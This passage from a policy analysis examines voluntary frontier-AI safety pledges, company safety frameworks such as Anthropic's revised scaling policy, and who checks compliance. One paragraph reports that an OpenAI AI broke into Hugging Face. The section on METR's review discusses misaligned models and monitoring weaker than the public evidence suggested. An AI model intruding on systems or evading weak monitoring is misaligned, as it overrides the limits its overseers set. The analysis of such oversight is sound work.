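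The White House still has some part in the process through the task force that agreed the hiring deadlines with the six companies. Stan reports that three of the task force's vice-chairs and the president's science adviser attended the meeting on the deadlines. The task force is part of the regulator, so it is not an intermediary, but it can at least ask in January why a company has no auditor. It has not announced any way to judge an audit's quality.

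*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. That seems right, since the accord adds an intermediary to a system in which companies still regulate themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", so the arrangement may change.

### States and companies as co-signatories in Paris

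The Paris Call of November 2026 gives governments a different role, because they signed the same text as the companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies on the first day, and says the text remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

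The published versions also differ in wording. All of them call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Élysée and Dutch versions add verification. This difference matters because verification is the task for which an intermediary would be most useful.

Governments helped make a rule for companies in Seoul, and in Paris they also took on duties themselves. Policymakers promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. States are therefore both rule-makers and targets, like the companies. The whistleblower channels could also give governments a new source of information, because an employee's report of a dangerous practice would work as a "fire alarm" that reaches them without passing through the company's management.

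On paper, the Call's general language describes a chain similar to the one for bank capital, running from national authorities through independent evaluators to developers. In this chain, the evaluators would be intermediaries with a proper link to a regulator.

The chain from regulator to intermediary to target is hard to trace because the text does not identify the authorities or settle which country's authority has jurisdiction over an American developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless took part in the talks. The Basel standards work because a bank's own supervisor has agreed to apply them, and no equivalent commitment exists for these three companies. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and the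 text contains no shared limits on risk that an authority could apply.

The Canadian list includes four civil society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, so it was already a plausible tacit intermediary. Its signature connects it openly with the rule-makers, but the Call gives it no specific role and no right to see non-public information.

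### The Ditchley Foundation and the Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the only case where a third party was visible between the convener and the companies before a text existed. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the confidential talks that followed the King's meeting, describes its role as facilitation. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says the foundation also drafted the ten-principle framework.

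It seems that companies contributed to the principles and some support them publicly, but it is unclear whether any signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. In its own announcement, the Ditchley Foundation says only that participants from these and other companies contributed, and lists no signatories. It quotes one company representative, George Osborne of OpenAI, who welcomed the principles and thanked the King but did not commit to following them. The foundation ran the process, so its wording deserves more weight than a second-hand report.

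The arrangement looks more like orchestration than anything at Seoul did. A constitutional monarch cannot command a technology company or a private foundation, but can lend prestige to a meeting. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, said that the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power". The King gave ideational support to a willing organisation with a similar goal, which then tried to influence the companies.

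If the principles are a voluntary rule, the foundation was an intermediary in the RIT sense in negotiating them. If they are only a statement of values, it was a broker, which the RIT definition excludes. In either case, the foundation has announced no plan to check what companies do next, though it says it will keep supporting international efforts on AI.

### Licensed private regulators

Researchers have proposed intermediaries for AI that would have much more power than any of these. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services, an idea they first circulated in 2019. They do not use the RIT model's terms, but under that model the government would be the regulator, the private regulators would be the intermediaries, and the companies would be the targets.

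The government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which banks' AI systems may approve fraudulent transactions. A private firm that wants to regulate banks must then show the government that its methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, achieve this outcome. If the government is satisfied, it licenses the firm. Every bank must buy regulation from one of the licensed firms, which compete with one another, and the government audits the firms to see whether they still meet the target.

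The government is the regulator here, the licensed firm is the intermediary and the bank is the target. The firm is also a secondary regulator, since it may write detailed requirements and penalise violations. This is delegation, because the firm works under a conditional grant of authority.

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, as Trump described. But if industry decides the details, companies make choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation, which Hadfield and Clark think democratic governments should make. Under their system, governments would choose the outcomes and private firms would choose the technical methods. Clark works for Anthropic, which has signed several of the pledges, so at least one senior figure in the industry has argued for a stronger intermediary than his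 company has so far had to accept.

The proposal might suit international meetings. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise one another's standards without agreeing on everything. No summit pledge has adopted it, probably for two reasons. A government needs legal authority to make a company buy regulation, and a host government has none over most of the companies it invites. The government would also have to set the outcome, whereas the Seoul text leaves that to each company.

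Private regulators are also harder to judge when the risks are severe. A government can count fraudulent transactions to see whether a private regulator is doing well, but catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of good regulation. Governments would have to use indirect signs, such as performance on safety tests, which may be less reliable.

The White House accord resembles half of this system. Companies buy a private checking service, but no government licenses the provider or sets the result it must achieve. Providers compete to satisfy their clients without also having to satisfy a government to get a licence, so competition may weaken the checks.

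### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* focuses on a different intermediary, the companies that supply computing power. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. The supplier can therefore see some of what the developer does and can cut off its access to the chips.

The paper describes four capacities. A provider can secure models and data against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who its customers are and some facts about their work, and enforce a rule by restricting access. If the law required a licence to train models above a certain size, a provider would notice a customer using enough chips for long enough to cross that line, check the customer's identity and licence, and refuse further service if the customer had none.

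The proposal relies on information that providers mostly already have because they need it for billing. They could probably use it to estimate how much computing power a job has used and tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. They cannot currently tell what data a customer is training on, or whether it has carried out a particular safety evaluation, unless they have direct access to its code and data. These limits help to explain why the mechanism does not fit the Seoul pledge, which depends on evaluations, thresholds and safeguards that providers largely cannot see. A provider could help to enforce a halt, but someone else would first have to establish that the company should stop.

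Many of the potential intermediaries are also targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run three of the largest cloud businesses, all signed at Seoul. Microsoft has partnered with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnered with Anthropic. Meta runs its own data centres. Such a provider might have to cut off its own research division or a company in which it has a financial interest. The paper recognises this and argues that the duties should also apply when a company supplies computing power to itself, but that would require someone to supervise the provider.

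The legal basis has also weakened. The paper used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as its case study because the order called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper also warns that developers could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopted the scheme. A summit would be a natural place to arrange this, but governments would have to agree on obligations for cloud providers rather than collect signatures from AI developers.

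### The answer at each stage

No single candidate is the intermediary throughout. The table shows who fits the definition at each stage of the three pledges that deal most directly with severe risk.

| Stage | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | None with a formal role | None known | None with a formal role |
| Negotiation | None known | None known | None known, though four civil society groups signed |
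| Implementation | Frontier Model Forum, tacitly and for its members; trusted actors, if a company consults them | None named | A network of public institutes may help to align evaluation methods |
| Monitoring | Evaluators, if a company invites them; readers of published frameworks, tacitly | External auditors, whom the companies hire | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Enforcement | None | None | None named; national authorities could act as regulators |

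Direct collaboration best describes how governments and companies reached these agreements. During implementation, the company mostly writes its own detailed rules, with help from industry peers and any outsiders it consults. The role of intermediaries has grown most in monitoring, from optional evaluators at Seoul to a compulsory step in the White House accord, although the company still chooses who checks it.

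Enforcement has changed least. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but they would act under ordinary law against wrongdoers in general. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a company's controls do not work, the accord provides for no step beyond the company's board committee.

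## How companies set the standards they promise to meet

Each Seoul signatory turns the general promise about severe risk into its own detailed rules and publishes them as a safety framework. The frameworks differ considerably, and Anthropic has rewritten its own several times.

### From a general promise to a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows how much a company has to decide to carry out its pledges. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that the policy helped to satisfy its 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments. The table follows one risk the policy covers, which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

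| What a company promised at Seoul | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons |
| Explain the safeguards | A package called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) has to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop attackers other than states from stealing the model's weights |
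| Assess whether a model has reached the threshold | Anthropic tests the model, and treats it as over the threshold if it cannot show that the model is far enough below |
| Say what happens if the risk is too high | Anthropic first tries interim measures, then withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate |

The Seoul text gives companies only loose guidance on content and determined none of the entries in the right-hand column. According to the copy in AGORA, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined, and companies should take account of emerging best practice and international standards.

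Governments planned to set some of the standards themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have moved the most important decision from companies to governments, but the Paris Call of November 2026 still contained none.

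Governments might have struggled to write a precise threshold themselves. Anthropic (2026) later admitted that the capability levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A government agency would have faced the same uncertainty, but it would not have lost sales by being cautious.

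Mistral AI, one of the signatories, has criticised this way of setting standards. It told Axios that it saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral was defending its open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls, after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked it last. Its criticism is fair, but letting each customer decide would produce even more standards than leaving the decision to developers.

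### Three frameworks on biological weapons

METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI give no such conditions, although all four companies made the Seoul promise to halt.

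The companies also disagree about which risks their frameworks should cover. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Cohere's instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Help with biological weapons is the easiest risk to compare because so many of the frameworks include it. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, and the OpenAI and Meta texts that METR quoted in December 2025.

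| Company | Threshold | Action it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Anthropic keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | A model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI needs "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment, and security controls during development |
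| Meta | AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, such as a small, low-skilled group mastering complex laboratory work | Meta will "stop development" if the risk is critical and it cannot reduce it |

The companies measure a model's help against different baselines, although their thresholds look alike. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks what AI would "uniquely" enable. If a new model gave a biology graduate dangerous help that a rival's free model already provides, it could cross OpenAI's threshold, because nobody had such help in 2021. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that the new model enables nothing unique. If every developer reasoned that way, each could point to the others' models and none would reach its threshold.

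Meta's action comes closest to the Seoul promise to halt. OpenAI says it does not deploy a model over this threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and a higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development too. Anthropic commits to particular safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide them. All three texts use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and each company decides whether its own models meet them.

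Companies can also move a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its second, higher threshold for novel weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the May version, a model must be able to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of specialists worldwide have, across the whole process from design to deployment, which seems harder. But the May version is easier to reach in another respect, because it includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the February version concerned damage "far beyond" it. Anthropic's one-line explanation was that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can compare the two versions, but without test results they cannot tell which models would cross one threshold and not the other.

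### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Since 2023, it had publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), some of the old commitments became plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The more demanding ones became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

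Two conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay a model if all the relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safety. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to dramatically speed up research. For now, this means research on AI itself. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not dramatically speed up AI research.

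Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its accompanying explanation, Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, that its tests gave ambiguous results, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

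A further reason is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic had already had trouble applying one threshold, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with one for a much greater acceleration of AI research. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it judged that the policy did not require one.

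The collective action argument is in tension with the Seoul pledge, in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI promised to halt under the same conditions as Anthropic. If the companies had trusted one another to keep that promise, the pledge would have partly solved the problem Anthropic describes. Anthropic's reasoning implies that it does not count on the pledge to restrain its rivals. Version 3.0 also omits the earlier statement that the policy helps to satisfy the Seoul commitments.

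Anthropic would prefer a stronger arrangement. In version 3.0 it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. In the regulator–intermediary–target model, this is a target asking for a regulator or intermediary that can judge it, provided that its competitors are judged too. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it has.

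They first criticized the revision but later became more positive about it. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that companies that copied its policy will weaken theirs. They argue that a pause would have sent the public a credible warning, whereas a published report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway would not provoke the same reaction. But they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further.

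The criticism became much more public in November, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement it had led, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Most of the prominent signatories are academics and campaigners, but they also include a co-founder of xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

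The statement does not specify which pledges it refers to. "Weakened" is a fair description of the February revision, since Anthropic itself says it replaced commitments with recommendations. But it is not fair to say the company did this "quietly", because it published its reasons the same day and the press covered them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

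The word fits an earlier change better. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, of October 2024, broadened this exception. A footnote now allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The policy's changelog omits this change from its long list of the version's most notable changes.

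### Whether the revision departs from the Seoul promise

The Seoul promise to halt makes no exception for what competitors do. Version 3.0 arguably departs from it by setting out a procedure for going ahead when the risk from AI across the industry is high. Anthropic would have to explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what benefits justify continuing. If that comparison played a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on safety, would have to approve the risk report.

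Anthropic's defenders could reply that the Seoul text allows such changes. Under the text, companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if the companies publish their reasons. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The text also lets companies define thresholds by any "relevant risk factors", so a company could define intolerable risk as the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models. Anthropic would then have changed its threshold without breaking its promise.

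People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised before. One commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conceded that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause. The commenter still found it strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as a promise that lapsed when others did not delay. Williams and Freund observe that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

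On balance, the revision probably does not break the text of the Seoul promise, but it departs from what an ordinary reader in 2024 would have understood the promise to mean. Anthropic had already introduced an exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024, five months after signing, so if such an exception is incompatible with Seoul, the departure began before 2026. The larger weakness is in the pledge, which lets companies revise all eight paragraphs, including the promise to halt. Britain and South Korea kept no power to approve or reject changes.

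Anthropic's later conduct is relevant, though it cannot settle what the text means. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it to. In June it suggested a worldwide slowdown, while repeating that rivals would pull ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This shows that a company can pause without having promised to. It also weakens the argument that a company acting alone would fall too far behind its rivals, although withholding a release sets a company back less than halting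 development, which the Seoul promise also covers.

Companies have loosened other rules they wrote for themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The Seoul text does not cover military use, but the pattern is similar because the company that made the rule could also withdraw it.

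### Expertise or capture in government rules

Companies' frameworks have influenced law as well as voluntary pledges. Anthropic writes that it hoped from the start that its policy would inform legislation, and it believes this has happened with California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The California law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds the developer itself uses. The EU code asks companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

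Legislators thus kept the arrangement in which the company chooses the threshold. This could be a sign of capture, or legislators may have found a working model and had no better one. The California law is some evidence against capture because it adds a legal duty to comply, which the Seoul signatories never had. However, a company can still comply easily by setting a weak threshold.

In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly reviewed and edited a draft US government framework for evaluating frontier models. If so, they helped write the tests that their own models may have to pass. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot see what the companies changed or whether officials accepted their edits.

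Companies' involvement in drafting a standard would not by itself prove capture. If officials proposed a biology test whose questions and answers were already online, a developer would know that its model might have memorised them, and replacing the questions would improve the test. If the same developer replaced a fixed pass mark with a requirement to take the results into account "as appropriate", the change would benefit the company and require no technical knowledge. A news report would describe both changes as companies editing a draft.

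The most useful evidence would be the successive drafts, with the companies' reasons for each change. Edits that consistently removed deadlines, pass marks or outside access would suggest capture, particularly if officials accepted them without consulting anyone else. Corrections that made tests harder to pass would suggest that the companies were contributing expertise. It would also matter whether independent evaluators, smaller developers and civil society groups saw the same draft, and whether the government had staff who could recognise a bad suggestion. If the regulator rejected some edits and could explain why, it would still be exercising its own judgement.

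A company can also support strict rules for selfish reasons. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and a large developer might welcome expensive requirements that its smaller competitors could not afford. Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, which is some evidence against that motive, but such a recommendation is easy to make in a company's own document. Its comments on bills and drafts would be better evidence, especially where a proposed rule would have cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

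## Who checks whether the pledges are kept

Two kinds of checker look at whether companies keep their pledges. Outside scorers read what companies publish, which requires no permission. Like anyone else, they can see when a company rewrites a threshold in its safety framework, but telling whether a model has crossed that threshold requires the test results. Evaluators with access test unreleased models or read internal documents, if the company allows it.

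### Scores based on public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to comprehensively score companies on the 2023 White House commitments. It covered 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff can access them. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

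The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%, or four points. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60%. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but all six were also among the first seven signatories, so they had more time to comply, and most of them are very large.

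Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple, scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no published evidence of protection, so a company's weights may still be secure. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but reply that companies that make public promises should be able to show publicly that they kept them, and that most could disclose more without harming themselves.

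Requiring public evidence is reasonable, but it means the 53% figure measures documented compliance. Actual compliance could be higher, because companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. It could also be lower, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The OECD's Hiroshima reports have the same problem, since nobody verifies those either.

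A later episode at OpenAI shows what such accounts can leave out. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before its AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests were then run without appropriate security checks. OpenAI could have earned a point by publishing a description of its testing that revealed none of this.

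The scope of the pledge is another problem. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the administration changed the threshold to the company's own best model. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each kind of company does.

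The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. A company that was already paying outsiders to find vulnerabilities in its products could earn a point for continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report, six months after making a pledge, on what it did for each commitment. The company could also use the report to explain what it would have done without the pledge, though only the company would know whether that was true.

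### Frameworks published after the Seoul summit

The Seoul pledge is easier to score in one respect, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having done so. No company had joined the list since March, when METR also counted 12.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
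|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A generous scorer could include both and count fourteen, but a strict one might count fewer than twelve, because four of the published frameworks omit the most demanding part of the pledge, which was to set conditions for halting development.

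None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework, and the other checks Chinese developers face do not seem to fill the gap. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that providers of AI services able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The state's assessments mainly concern content and security. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make Seoul-style frameworks compulsory.

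Zhang and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not sign at Seoul, tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. Someone scoring DeepSeek from public documents could give it little credit for these tests and could not tell whether the results were reassuring.

Outsiders can go further when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute linked to the government, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and judged two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. Such testing needs no permission, but it happens after release, and the Seoul pledge is mostly about what a company does before release.

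### Evaluators who need the company's consent

An evaluator with access can answer questions that a scorer cannot. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The public version may refuse to discuss the subject, so testing it reveals little about what the model knows. An evaluator needs a version without those refusals and enough time before release to test it properly, and only the developer can provide both.

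The taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements that grew out of the Bletchley summit, because no British law obliges developers to submit their models. The government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would publish selected results, but withhold proprietary information and anything that could affect national security. In its first results, published in May 2024, the institute identified five models only by colours, so readers could not connect a poor result with a company. It has since published results for named models.

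Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), is also publicly funded and belongs to a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), goes further by letting the federal government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026).

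The framework for these reviews was confidential. In September, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it and arguing that the government should also develop it openly (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the criteria, outsiders cannot know what a model has to do to pass. Even if a government had excellent access to models, the public could still have no way to tell whether a company had kept its pledge.

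METR, the non-profit organisation that keeps the list of frameworks, relies mainly on donations. It has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and credits for using them. A company that shares internal information with METR can set conditions that reduce METR's control over what it publishes. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said that its other reports had not required such approval.

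| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | The institute, which withholds proprietary and security-sensitive material |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | The US government, within the limits of its agreements |
| METR | Mainly donors | Each company's consent | METR, subject to any confidentiality terms |

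All three can lose their access if a developer stops cooperating. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The same question applies to any developer that decides who may evaluate it and on what terms.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an unusually detailed example of what access can reveal. The review examines Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their designers did not intend.

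METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but reporting only that METR agreed would be misleading. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the company's practices stay the same. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

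METR had also seen examples, omitted from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside scorer working from the published report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. The 17% score for securing model weights may be too low, since companies may have been doing more than they disclosed. Scoring by disclosure can therefore err in either direction, and a scorer cannot tell which from the documents alone.

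METR could tell readers that the withheld examples had changed its view, but readers could not examine the examples themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement. The review gives them some reason to, since an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to criticise Anthropic's report so bluntly. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR material that counted against it.

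A developer that lets in a critical evaluator may have its weaknesses published, so readers comparing companies could easily conclude that a developer that lets nobody in is safer. The review also covered only one kind of risk, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has kept its Seoul promises on others, such as biological weapons.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on a company's staff as well as its documents. On 9 October 2026, eleven days before METR's review of Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

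The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to "safety concerns or speaking out".

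The public accounts do not show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. An employee could disclose information that company policy protects while raising a genuine safety concern with an evaluator. Companies need some limits on what staff may share, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

The dismissals could make evaluation harder whatever the reason for them. If an evaluator asks whether a monitoring system works as the company has described it, an engineer who fears dismissal may repeat the official description or refer the question to a lawyer. The evaluator would then learn little more than an outside scorer could. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this risk, because both sides would know the limits beforehand.

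OpenAI signed the Paris Call a month later. In the Dutch government's version, developers recognise the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers", which is weaker than promising to establish them. Policymakers separately promise to provide channels for whistleblowers. These would help staff reach a government, but the promise does not cover routine conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

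### How checkers can lose their independence

Abbott and colleagues describe four forms of capture, three of which involve intermediaries. Each of those three could affect the evaluators, though applying them to AI pledges is an inference from the theory.

A developer could capture its evaluator by controlling access. Money is the usual means of capture, but METR's policy on payment rules that out for METR, and the concern does not apply to government institutes. An evaluator might soften a harsh report for fear that the company will invite someone else next time. METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it did not do so in that case. Outsiders will find such pressure hard to detect elsewhere, because a company can always give a technical or legal reason for withdrawing access.

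METR is also closer to the rules than a typical outside reviewer. It proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, has written example drafts, and offers support to companies considering one. Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not assess them objectively. METR makes no money from this, so the main risk is that it would be slow to conclude that the whole approach is flawed, even while criticising how particular companies apply it.

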